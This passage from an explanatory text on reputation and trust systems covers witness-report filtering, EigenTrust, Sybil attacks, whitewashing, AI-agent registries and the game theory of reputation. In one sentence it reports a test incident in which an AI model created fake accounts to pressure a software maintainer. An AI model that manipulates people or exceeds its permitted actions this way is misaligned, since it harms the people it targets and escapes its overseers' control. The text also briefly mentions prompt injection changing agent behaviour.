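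Whenever some witnesses lied, TRAVOS had an average error no higher than the beta system's. TRAVOS's error shrank as the buyer gained experience with the witnesses, while the beta system's stayed the same because that system does not learn about individual witnesses. Both methods beat a buyer that guessed 0.5 for every supplier when half the witnesses lied, but did worse than that guess when all of them lied, although TRAVOS's shortfall was smaller. The beta system had a small advantage in one setting, where every witness was noisy and the buyer had fewer than ten past dealings with each. The noise averaged out to zero there, so dropping outliers was sensible.

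Reports could also make a buyer with its own experience worse off. When half the witnesses lied and the buyer had only ten past dealings with each, a buyer that combined reports with direct evidence made larger errors for a time than one that used direct evidence alone. The problem disappeared with 20 past dealings per witness.

A harder problem is that the agent can check an opinion only by dealing with the supplier. If a witness warns against the supplier, the agent doesn't order and never finds out whether the warning was true. The witness's weight for bad opinions then stays at its starting value of 0.2. At that weight, a report of eight failures and no successes counts for less than one outcome, so warnings have little effect whether they are true or false.

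### Dropping the outliers

The beta system can filter out unfair reports without any history with the witnesses. According to Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen's *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, the system first pools all reports into one estimate. It then draws the beta distribution for each witness's report and cuts off a small tail, for example 1%, at each end. If the pooled estimate falls in one of the tails, the system discards that report as unfair.

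Suppose four witnesses report 7–1 and a fifth, a competitor of the supplier, reports 0–8. The pooled record is 28–12, which gives an estimate of 0.69. A 7–1 report is compatible with pooled estimates between 0.46 and 0.98, but a 0–8 report is compatible only with estimates up to 0.40, so the filter discards the fifth report and the estimate rises to 0.85. If instead one honest witness reports 7–1 and four competitors report 0–8, the pooled estimate is 0.19. The filter then discards the honest report and the estimate falls to 0.03, so the false reports do more damage than they would under plain pooling.

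An agent cannot assume that most reporters are honest. Teacy and colleagues give the example of a supplier that nobody has dealt with yet, so the only agents that report on it are those with a reason to lie. One party can also create a majority by running many false identities, which is called a Sybil attack.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a market to compare the filter with TRAVOS and with their own method, which combines the two. Their method scores each witness on how well its ratings match the buyer's own experience and how well they match everyone else's ratings, giving more weight to the buyer's experience as it grows. TRAVOS generally beat the filter, which did much worse once most buyers were dishonest and also suffered when witnesses flooded the system with ratings. But the filter did better when buyers had little experience and most witnesses were honest. TRAVOS also did badly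 when suppliers changed their behaviour a lot, because reports that were accurate when made could later look false. The combined method did best overall. The ranking deserves some caution because Zhang and colleagues were testing their own method, but it makes sense for a buyer to rely on the consensus until it has enough experience of its own to judge witnesses.

### Social ties, roles and references

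Other models use evidence besides past outcomes. Sabater and Sierra's *REGRET* adds a social dimension. In their model, ReGreT, an agent uses a map of who is connected to whom to choose witnesses and weigh their reports. It also judges a supplier partly by the agents around it and partly by its role, such as buyer or seller. Huynh and colleagues object that ReGreT doesn't explain how an agent gets such a map. Their model, FIRE, combines direct evidence and witness reports with role-based rules, for example that a seller from the agent's own company is honest, and with references that the supplier collects from past customers. References help an agent that has just arrived and knows no witnesses, because the supplier has an incentive to provide them. The same incentive makes them weak evidence. A supplier with 50 customers will show references from the happiest five, and even if all five are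 genuine, the agent learns little about the other 45. The 2006 version of FIRE assumes that all agents report honestly.

### EigenTrust

An agent can base its trust in a witness on other agents' reports, and its trust in those agents on further reports. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina use this whole chain of reports in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, in which users' computers, called peers, download files from one another and some peers share fake files. The basic calculation has three steps.

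1. Each peer i takes its number of good downloads from each peer j and subtracts the number of bad ones. It replaces negative results with 0.
2. It divides these numbers by their total, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. Call the rating that i gives to j cᵢⱼ. Without this step, a peer could increase its influence simply by handing out enormous ratings.
3. All peers start with equal scores. In each round, a peer's new score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the current score of the peer that gave it: tⱼ ← c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … The rounds continue until the scores settle.

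In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten rounds. A peer's final score is the share of time a visitor would spend there while walking through the network, moving from peer i to peer j with probability cᵢⱼ.

Take three agents with these differences between good and bad dealings:

| Rater | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 3 | 1 |
| **B** | 2 | – | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | 0 | – |

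A gives B a rating of 0.75 and C 0.25, B gives A and C 0.5 each, and C gives A 1.0. All three start with a score of 0.33. After the first round, A has 0.50 and B and C have 0.25 each. After the second, A and B have 0.375 each and C has 0.25. The scores settle at 0.42 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.26 for C.

Now two cheats, D and E, join and give good ratings only to each other. C has one good dealing with D, so C's ratings become 0.75 for A and 0.25 for D. A visitor who moves from C to D can then only go back and forth between D and E, so in the long run those two hold all the trust in the network.

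To prevent this, EigenTrust reserves a share of the weight, a, for peers that the system trusts from the start, such as those of its designers. In each round every peer receives 1 − a times its usual score, and the pre-trusted peers divide the remaining a among themselves. In terms of the walk, the visitor now and then jumps back to a pre-trusted peer. If A is pre-trusted and a is 0.2, the scores settle as follows:

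| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cheats join | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | – | – |
| With the cheats, nothing reserved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 between them | |
| With the cheats, 0.2 reserved for A | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The cheats now have 0.18 between them, all of it due to C's one good dealing with D. The defence depends on choosing the pre-trusted peers well. If D were one of them, the reserve would give trust to the cheats. Kamvar and colleagues wanted a network that needs no central authority to police it, but someone still has to choose the pre-trusted peers.

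Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network with 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, in which up to 70% of all peers were malicious. Peers chose whom to download from at random, but those with higher scores were more likely to be chosen. When 40% of peers formed a clique that served only fake files and praised its own members, about 87% of downloads were fake without the scores and about 10% with them. Good peers also served bad files by mistake in 5% of cases, so 10% was fairly close to the best possible result.

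Subtler attacks were more effective: when malicious peers served genuine files half the time, 28% of all downloads were fake. In the most efficient attack, one group of "spies" served only genuine files, earned high scores, and passed its trust on to a second group that served fakes. To place 5,000 fake downloads, attackers using spies had to provide about 400 genuine files, compared with more than 1,000 without spies.

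The spies exploit EigenTrust's assumption that peers who serve good files also give honest ratings. EigenTrust uses one score for both. An agent that keeps separate records for them, as TRAVOS does, could discover that a spy's files are good and its recommendations worthless. EigenTrust also has no defense against a peer that sends a virus with every hundredth file, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. For the purchasing agent, a supplier that delivers 99 times in 100 is a good hire unless the hundredth order costs more than 990.

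The purchasing agent could not compare an EigenTrust score with its threshold of 0.75, because all the scores add up to 1 and so measure only relative trust. A's 0.42 doesn't mean that A delivers 42% of the time, and the scores would still add up to 1 if every supplier in the market were bad. EigenTrust also turns negative ratings into 0, so it treats a supplier that has let the rater down the same as one the rater has never dealt with. The agent could use these scores to choose among suppliers or to weigh witnesses, but it needs something like the beta model to decide whether to hire anyone.

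### One score for everyone, or one for each trustor

EigenTrust produces the same scores no matter which peer asks. A marketplace can publish such a global score, and a newcomer can use it at once. But the score is misleading when a supplier treats customers differently. If a supplier serves 99 buyers well and the purchasing agent badly, its global score stays high and the agent keeps losing money. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that a peer mix the global score with its own ratings, in any proportion, to avoid peers that serve it badly. Jøsang and Ismail go further and regard all reputation as relative to whoever provides the feedback, with no objective reputation behind it.

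A score can also be personal from the start. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates providers for AI agents that buy services on blockchains, using records of who paid whom. A provider's rating depends on the paths of payments that lead to it from the buyer's own trusted network. One of the paper's three algorithms measures the maximum flow along these paths, treating payments like pipes of different widths. Payments among a group of cheats don't raise their ratings for a buyer if no pipe leads from that buyer to the group.

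Ramji and colleagues used 66 million transactions, worth $6.1 million, to simulate attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of everything these buyers had spent. This was about 23 times harder than manipulating the standard method, which recommends what similar buyers have used. However, personal scores don't cover new buyers, because a new buyer has no trusted network from which the paths can start.

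### Pooled ratings among AI agents

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a global reputation system that lets AI agents share what they learn about tools, data sources and one another. An agent looks up a tool's score before using the tool and afterwards submits a rating between 0 and 1 with a written reason.

Cairn's scores come from the beta model with two changes. Old evidence fades with time instead of with each new rating, and loses half its weight every three days. Cairn also pulls the beta estimate p towards 0.5 when there is little evidence:

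score = cp + (1 − c)/2, where c = n/(n + 3)

and n is the weight of the evidence that remains. One rating of 0 for an unknown tool lowers p to 1/3, but the score only to 0.458, so a single slanderer can't do much harm.

The beta estimate already leans towards 0.5 when records are short, so Cairn corrects for short records twice. A fresh record of 7–1 has an estimate of 0.80 but a score of 0.72. A purchasing agent that compared the score with its threshold would need to see seven perfect ratings before it hired a newcomer, but only three if it used the beta estimate. The agent would do better to work out p and use the confidence c separately.

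In simulations, Chard and colleagues had agents call on one another and rate the results. With enough ratings, the scores of unreliable agents differed from their true success rates by an average of 0.017. Agents that always gave wrong answers were easy to detect as long as others kept using them. F1, which is 1 when the system flags every bad agent and no good ones, was 1.00 when agents picked partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured high scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents refused to deal with anyone who scored below 0.5 or had too few ratings, because the refused agents received no further ratings that could add to the evidence against them. The purchasing agent's rule has the same effect on a supplier stuck just below the threshold.

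Those agents gave wrong answers but rated others truthfully. Dishonest ratings were more dangerous. Slanderers, who rated every peer 0, caused almost no false alarms while they were a minority. As they approached half the population, the system began to flag nearly all the honest agents. Cliques whose members rated one another highly and everyone else poorly went undetected once they were no longer a minority. One would expect both failures from a scorer that gives every rater equal weight. Weighting raters by their past accuracy might have made these failures less severe, but it would have required a separate record for each rater.

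Cairn worked better against camouflage, where an agent behaves well for a while and then turns bad. It flagged 95% of these agents within the simulated period and the rest when the simulation ran longer. But once other agents avoided a flagged agent, the evidence against it faded. They gradually began using it again, and it did more damage before Cairn flagged it again.

Chard and colleagues also tried the rating scheme on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A language model rated three comments from each of 5,000 agents. Its ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes (0.03) or their "karma", the site's own reputation score (0.02). A second model that rated some of the same comments mostly agreed with the first (0.85). Popularity on Moltbook is therefore almost useless as a guide to quality as these models judge it. We can't tell from ratings of comments whether the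 models' judgments would predict how an agent behaves when someone relies on it.

Even accurate ratings help only if agents find them. In a test on Cairn's real data, Chard and colleagues searched for tools by describing a task. When the right tool had mostly bad ratings, it appeared among the top five results 34% of the time, compared with 72% for other tools. This happened because reports of failure resemble a task description less than reports of success do. An agent that searches this way and finds no warning about a tool should not conclude that the tool is safe.

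## False identities and fresh starts

Every method described so far attaches a record to a name and assumes that the same party always uses that name and uses no others. These assumptions often fail on the internet, where creating a new name takes a few keystrokes. A supplier can escape a record of failures by changing its name, or use several names to vouch for itself. A name can also keep its record after the party using it changes, as may happen when a developer replaces the model behind an AI agent.

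### Dropping a bad name

Whitewashing means abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Suppose a supplier has failed on all eight of its orders. The beta model gives it a trust estimate of 0.1 and a newcomer 0.5, so the supplier gains by registering again. When suppliers can change names freely, estimates below a newcomer's don't last, because the suppliers that earn them have an incentive to re-register.

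False identities also hurt honest newcomers. Suppose nine in ten new suppliers deliver, which would justify a base rate of 0.9, but the tenth registers under a new name after each failure and uses five names in a month. The agent then sees 14 new names, of which nine deliver. The base rate falls to 9/14, or 0.64, and the agent should turn every newcomer away.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that a loss of this kind is unavoidable. In their model, members of a large population play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Players can see what each name has done but cannot tell a real newcomer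 from an old player with a new name.

Players with permanent names can sustain cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheat earns a payoff of 2, takes a new name and meets a cooperative partner again.

Players can remove this temptation by treating newcomers badly, which Friedman and Resnick call making them pay their dues. When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with some probability q. The newcomer loses 2 each time this happens, and the veteran gains 1. Since a newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α, and a veteran meets a newcomer with probability α, a newcomer expects to earn less per round than a veteran by

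2(1 − α)q + αq = (2 − α)q.

A player who cheats gains 1 now and suffers this penalty in the next round if it is still in the game, which has probability 1 − α. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if (1 − α)(2 − α)q is at least 1. With α = 0.1, q has to be about 0.585. A newcomer then expects −0.05 in its first round while a veteran expects 1.06, and the average over all players is 0.947 instead of 1.

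In general, dues reduce the average player's payoff by α/(2 − α) per round, ignoring mistakes. This loss is 0.5% of the gains from cooperation if players stay for 100 rounds, but 11% if they stay for five. Easily replaced names therefore do the most harm where people come and go quickly.

If players never made mistakes, a community could distrust newcomers only when somebody cheated in the previous round. The threat alone would keep everyone honest, so no newcomer would ever be distrusted. But real players slip, for example when a lost connection looks like bad sportsmanship. If 1,000 players each slip once in a hundred rounds, only about one round in 23,000 passes without a slip, and newcomers are distrusted almost every time.

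Friedman and Resnick prove that no other convention does noticeably better than dues when the population is large, mistakes are rare but do occur, and α is below 0.3. Veterans must expect to do better than newcomers by at least as much as a player can gain from cheating, or somebody will cheat and start again under a new identity. Letting veterans exploit newcomers creates this gap with the least total loss, because the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses. If two newcomers defected against each other instead, each would lose 1 and nobody would gain.

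The same reasoning counts against small trial orders as a deterrent. A small order loses the gains a full order would bring, whereas a discount on a full order passes money from the new supplier to the buyer. Friedman and Resnick observe that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. But the players in their model differ only in their histories, so it leaves out what a buyer can learn about a supplier's ability from a trial order.

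### Entry fees and names that last

A marketplace could replace dues with an entry fee for each name. If it shares the fees among existing members, nothing is wasted. But then some members will stay just to collect their share, and those who expect to leave soon won't earn their fee back.

If the marketplace keeps the entry fees, there may be no single fee that works for everyone. In Friedman and Resnick's example, α is 0.1 and a unit of money is worth 1 to a poor player but only 0.01 to a rich one. To stop a rich player from cheating and paying again, the fee F must satisfy 0.9 × 0.01F ≥ 1, so it has to be at least about 111. A poor player will stay out at that fee, because a lifetime of cooperation gains them at most about 10. A fee of 5 would let poor players in, but rich players would still gain by cheating and paying again.

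Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a name that a person can't replace. An intermediary issues each person at most one such name per community, and everyone distrusts people who use any other name. Anyone who wants others to cooperate with them must therefore use the irreplaceable name. This restores the level of cooperation that permanent names allow, regardless of the players' wealth.

The name can still be anonymous if the intermediary certifies it with a blind signature, which Friedman and Resnick explain using an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The applicant now has a certified name that the intermediary has never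 seen. Software can do the same with encryption keys.

The intermediary still has to recognise a person who applies twice. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites John Douceur's result that nobody can prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. Some designs have people attend events called pseudonym parties to prove in person that they are distinct. Ramji and colleagues point out that such standards for human identity translate poorly to software agents. One person can run a thousand agents, so an irreplaceable name would have to belong to the owner, and all the owner's agents would have to share the record attached to that name.

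### Many names at once

A whitewasher uses one name after another, while a Sybil attacker uses many at the same time. An AI system can also mount a Sybil attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a large class of formulas for combining a marketplace's ratings can't stop an agent from improving its rank with false identities. These formulas, called symmetric reputation functions, use only the pattern of ratings and ignore who the agents are, so if two agents swap places in the pattern, they also swap scores.

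The three agents from the EigenTrust example show why. A scored 0.42, B 0.32 and C 0.26. To climb from last place, C creates three false agents that copy the whole pattern:

| Real agents | C's false agents |
|---|---|
| A gives B 3 and C 1 | A′ gives B′ 3 and C′ 1 |
| B gives A 2 and C 2 | B′ gives A′ 2 and C′ 2 |
| C gives A 3 | C′ gives A′ 3 |

The two halves look the same in the ratings, so any symmetric function, however sophisticated, must give A′ the same score as A. EigenTrust's basic calculation, without pre-trusted peers, gives each 0.21. C now owns an agent that ties for first place, and if it copied the pattern nine times, it would own nine of the ten agents at the top. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which an attacker needs only one extra identity.

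### Scores measured from a starting point

Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric functions resist Sybil attacks. Suppose A scores each agent by the maximum flow from A to that agent, treating each rating as the width of a pipe. B scores 3. C also scores 3, with 1 arriving directly and 2 through B. The false agents score 0 because no path leads to them from A. C can open a path by giving A′ a rating of a million, but everything that reaches A′ must first pass through C, so no false agent can score more than the 3 that C has earned from real agents.

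Maximum flow protects scores better than ranks. If part of B's score came through C, C could overtake B by withdrawing its good rating of B. Loiseau names PathRank as a method that protects both. It scores agents by their shortest path from the starting agent. Any agent ranked above C is closer to the start, so its shortest path doesn't run through C, and C can't lengthen it.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues object in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that limiting each false agent's score does not limit the total. If A gives an order to every agent that scores 3, and C runs 100 agents that each score 3, C gets 100 orders based on work it did once.

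A payment system can meet this objection by making each payment use up trust. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes such a system for AI agents, in which a payment reserves capacity on every link along its path. A satisfied buyer releases the capacity for reuse, while a complaint cancels it permanently. In the paper's example, honest agents have two links into a cheat's group, each with a capacity of 10. The cheat can add identities and have them trust one another up to 1,000, but honest buyers never have more than 20 at risk in the group. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. As with EigenTrust, somebody must still choose honest agents to start from.

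Ramji and colleagues' Anduin relies on the same principle, which works because some payment records are harder to fake than others. In their account, an attacker can record a payment between two of its own accounts for just a network fee, but it has to pay in full when it buys from someone else, and it can't forge a payment by the buyer at all. Ranking providers by their number of customers counts payments that an attacker can fake for just the fee. Anduin avoids this, but its protection fails if the attacker already owns one of the providers that the buyer pays.

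A rating can resist attack without becoming less useful. Ramji and colleagues tested how often a ranking's top provider was the next new one a buyer chose. One of their algorithms got this right for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for ranking by number of customers. Buyers can choose badly, though, so the test measures popularity with similar buyers better than it measures quality.

### A public registry of AI agents

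The ERC-8004 registries of AI agents show what happens when names and ratings are both easy to create. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, which came out in June 2026 and was revised in October, covers all registrations and feedback on three blockchains from the launch in late January to 13 May. By then the registries held 173,473 agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback. Zhang and colleagues put the number of agents registered in blockchain-based AI markets at more than 550,000 by October.

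Most of these registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. These figures are based on what the files declare, so the share of agents with a working service could be lower, even though the abstract of *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* calls the services live.

Anyone can rate an agent except its owner or operator, and an owner can get around this rule by opening another account. Raters don't have to show that they ever used the agent. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

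Suppose an agent has 20 ratings that average 80, and buyers look for an average of 90. If ratings stop at 100, a cheat needs 20 perfect ones to lift the agent to 90, which would cost about five cents at Base's median fee of $0.0027 per rating. But ERC-8004 sets no practical maximum, so a single rating of 290 has the same effect. The median agent needed only one rating of 100 to reach 90. The median agent's income on Base was 259 times the cost of that rating, but still only 70 cents, so there was little to steal so far. The study did not test whether fake ratings had cost anyone money.

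The researchers looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who first put money into each reviewer's account, and flagged those whose funding led back to a common source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after filtering | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

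A shared source of funds is indirect evidence of false reviewers, since unrelated customers of one exchange could get their first money from the same account. But the largest groups also reviewed many agents with repeated scores and identical labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Even if the true share of false reviewers is well below the flagged share, a buyer can't tell which ratings to believe.

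ERC-8004's designers never meant the plain average to serve as a trust score. The specification warns that unfiltered feedback invites Sybil attacks and leaves filtering to whoever uses the data. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* argues that the services that were supposed to do this don't yet exist, and proposes changes to the standard itself:

- Mark which registrations belong to working agents.
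- Fix a unit and range for each type of rating.
- Replace the average with a median or trimmed mean, and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Tie feedback to a payment or task.
- Make influence over a score cost more as the value at stake rises, for example with a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses.
- Group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, and cap the influence of each group.

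Nobody has yet tested these changes together, and some would do little alone. A median resists a few extreme ratings but fails once false reviewers supply more than half of all ratings, as the flagged reviewers did on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Proof of payment is weak if a cheat can pay itself and lose only the network fee. A cheat that knows about the funding filter can evade it by funding its accounts from separate sources. The most promising proposals make influence expensive, since an attacker can't avoid them just by creating more accounts.

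### Substitutes for reputation

If ratings are this easy to fake, the purchasing agent may do better with evidence that doesn't depend on them. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare reputation with the alternatives that protocols for AI agents offer. The weakest is the agent's own description of itself, which they regard as useful for finding candidates but not for choosing among them. The others each settle part of the question:

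| Substitute | What the purchasing agent gets | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Vouched identity | A signed statement from an auditor about who the supplier is or what it can do | Whether the auditor is reliable and the statement still true |
| Cryptographic proof | Evidence that the supplier ran the agreed program | Whether the program and its input were any good |
| Forfeitable deposit | A financial reason for the supplier to deliver | Who decides that it failed, and whether it gains more by cheating |
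| Limits on action | A ceiling on the damage | Whether the supplier will deliver anything useful |

Vouched identity helps against impostors and whitewashing, but it only describes the supplier at the time of the audit. Language-model agents can change their behaviour within a single conversation if they read text containing malicious instructions, an attack called prompt injection, and a certificate from last month does not rule this out. Cryptographic proof is more current, but it takes a lot of computation to produce and works only for tasks that somebody can specify and check.

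A deposit must be large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, even after allowing for the chance of getting away with it. If a supplier saves 20 by sending rubbish, and the buyer can prove the fault half the time, the deposit has to be at least 40. Like an entry fee, a deposit shuts out honest suppliers that can't afford it. Deposits also require a trusted judge, which is why Friedman and Resnick saw an advantage in plain fees.

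Deposits don't necessarily stop Sybil attacks either. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, Chitra, Penna and Schneider study networks whose operators pledge the same deposit to several services. An operator can split its deposit among several identities and either attack with many of them or keep some out of the attack. They prove that no rule for confiscating deposits prevents both strategies.

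Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough, and recommend stronger ones as the possible harm grows. An agent could rely on self-descriptions and credentials to read public data, but should demand proofs and large deposits before a costly, irreversible action. It could use reputation to help rank candidates, but should still apply these checks. Hu and Rong compare designs without testing them, but their conclusion fits the reliance rule that larger losses require stronger evidence.

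Limits on action are especially useful with strangers because, like compensation for a failed order, they lower the threshold for hiring. If the purchasing agent checks a sample before it pays, and so cuts its loss from a failure to 5, the threshold falls to 5/15, or 0.33. A newcomer at 0.5 is then worth hiring, with an expected gain of 2.5. A cheat with 100 names could still cost the agent 5 under each name, so the agent also needs to cap its total risk from newcomers.

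## Reputation as a reason to behave well

Knowing that buyers read their records can change how suppliers behave. A seller who cheats one buyer damages her reputation and loses chances to deal with others (Arbel, 2024). Reputation therefore both helps trustors learn what a trustee is like and gives the trustee a reason to behave well.

Reputation's two uses, as evidence and as an incentive, can conflict. The better the incentive works, the less a good record reveals about what a supplier would do without it. Suppose a supplier could save 20 on each order by sending rubbish, and delivers only because it would lose later orders if it failed. After 50 deliveries, the beta model gives p as 51/52, or 0.98. If the supplier then decides to close down after one more order, the true chance that it delivers that order is 0, because it no longer has later orders to lose.

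In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) tested three rating systems in a laboratory market with 60 rounds. Under all three, the quality of the goods fell towards zero in the last rounds. Cabral and Hortacsu found that eBay sellers receive more negative feedback just before they leave than they do on average over their whole time on the site. The eBay result is harder to interpret because some sellers may leave after their business has already gone wrong.

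### When the future outweighs the gain from cheating

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the future has to matter. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3 a round, mutual defection pays 1, and a player that defects against a cooperator gets 5. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the player is impatient or if the game may stop. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. The two options are worth:

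- always cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- defecting now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection 5.67, so the player defects. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since two players who each expect the other to defect will still defect. Ending cooperation for good is also a harsh response to a defection that may have been a mistake, and more forgiving strategies exist.

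The supplier faces a similar choice. If it earns 5 on each honest order and can gain an extra 20 by cheating once, it should stay honest when 5δ/(1 − δ) is at least 20, so δ must be at least 0.8. If it earned nothing on honest orders, because the purchasing agent always bargained it down to cost, it would gain by cheating at any δ below 1. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) makes the same point about markets in general. Sellers with good reputations must be able to charge more, or they have no reason to protect their reputations.

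### Partners who never meet again

Most buyers in a large marketplace deal with a given supplier once. If the supplier's weight on another order from the same buyer is 0.1, it risks only 5 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.56, in future profit by cheating, so it cheats. If all buyers share a record and refuse any supplier that has cheated anyone, the relevant weight is the one on the next order from any buyer. If that weight is 0.95, the supplier has 95 in future profit to lose, so it treats even one-time buyers well.

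An incomplete record can still deter cheating. If only half of cheated buyers report the cheating, the expected loss is 47.5, still more than the 20 gained. Resnick and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about half of eBay's buyers left feedback, even though a selfish buyer would not bother.

*Litigation and Online Reputation* (Bakos and Dellarocas, 2002) describes reputation networks as the main way of securing honest trade in early medieval Europe, before large states could enforce contracts. In laboratory studies that Resnick and colleagues review, strangers playing the investment game sent and returned more money when they learned how their partners had treated others. In a similar buying and selling game, records of past behavior also made strangers more trusting and more trustworthy, but less so than repeated dealings with the same partner did.

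### A small chance of honesty

The argument for cooperation breaks down if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has anything to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Yet people in experiments often cooperate in games of known length. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little uncertainty about the other player can explain this. In the same year Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, used the idea to explain why a chain store might fight its first few competitors at a loss to scare off later ones.

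The uncertainty is about what economists call the player's type. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a supplier is committed, meaning that it delivers however strong the temptation not to. Otherwise it is an opportunist and cares only about profit. One hundred buyers place one order each, in turn, and each sees the full record. Everyone knows that the hundredth order is the last. The supplier values later orders as much as the present one, and buyers need p to be at least 0.75. The solution comes from working backwards.

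1. On the last order an opportunist cheats, so the buyer hires only if the chance that the supplier is committed is at least 0.75.
2. On the order before, an opportunist sometimes cheats and sometimes delivers. It delivers just often enough that a delivery raises the chance of commitment to 0.75. If that chance starts at μ, the overall probability of delivery is μ/0.75. The buyer wants this to be at least 0.75, so μ must be at least 0.75², or 0.56.
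3. Each further order that remains multiplies the required chance by 0.75 again. With 11 orders left it is 0.75¹¹, or 0.042, which is less than 5%.

An opportunist therefore delivers the first 89 orders, because cheating would reveal its type and end its business. It starts to cheat only in the last 11. In a run of 1,000 orders, it would deliver the first 989.

This example also shows the conflict between the two jobs. After 89 deliveries, the beta estimate of the probability of delivery is 90/91, or 0.99. But the chance that the supplier is committed is still 5%, because an opportunist would have delivered the same 89 orders. The actual probability of delivery is about 0.89 on the next order and 0.75 on each one after that, as long as the record stays clean.

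Real buyers and suppliers may not reason so many steps ahead. But in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in the laboratory and concluded that it appears to predict behaviour well.

### Why such reputations fade

In the example, a single failure exposed the opportunist. Real failures can also be bad luck, and this changes the result. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones. In terms of a supplier and its buyers, their example has these payoffs, with the supplier's first:

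| | Buyer trusts | Buyer holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the supplier makes a low effort, the buyer doesn't trust it, and each gets a payoff of 1. If the supplier could commit to high effort, buyers would trust it and it would get 2. Buyers see only whether past outcomes were good or bad, which depends on both effort and luck. Fudenberg and Levine had already shown that if there is even a small chance that the supplier is a type that always makes a high effort, a patient enough supplier can earn an average close to 2.

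Cripps and colleagues prove that an opportunist can't keep this reputation forever. If buyers expected an opportunist to make a high effort every time, as a committed supplier would, they would put every bad outcome down to luck and go on trusting. The opportunist would then lose nothing by slacking, so it would slack. An opportunist must therefore slack at least some of the time. This makes its outcomes slightly worse than a committed supplier's, and after enough of them buyers almost certainly work out its type. From then on it can earn only what it could have earned if they had known from the start. If high effort succeeds 90% of the time and low effort 30%, that is between 1 and 1.83.

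An agent with a long record is more tempted to behave badly, because one more failure hardly lowers the estimate of its trustworthiness, although the effects of repeated failures add up.

The theorem sets no limit on how long the reputation lasts, so it could last for most of a supplier's life. It also assumes the supplier's type never changes. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need some source of new doubt, such as the chance that a business will change hands. A forgetting factor has a similar effect on incentives. At λ = 0.9, a failure lowers even the best possible score from 0.917 to 0.833, so the supplier always has some reputation to lose.

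### Cashing in a reputation

A trustee can also sacrifice its good reputation for a single dishonest gain. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying, and the sale fell through.

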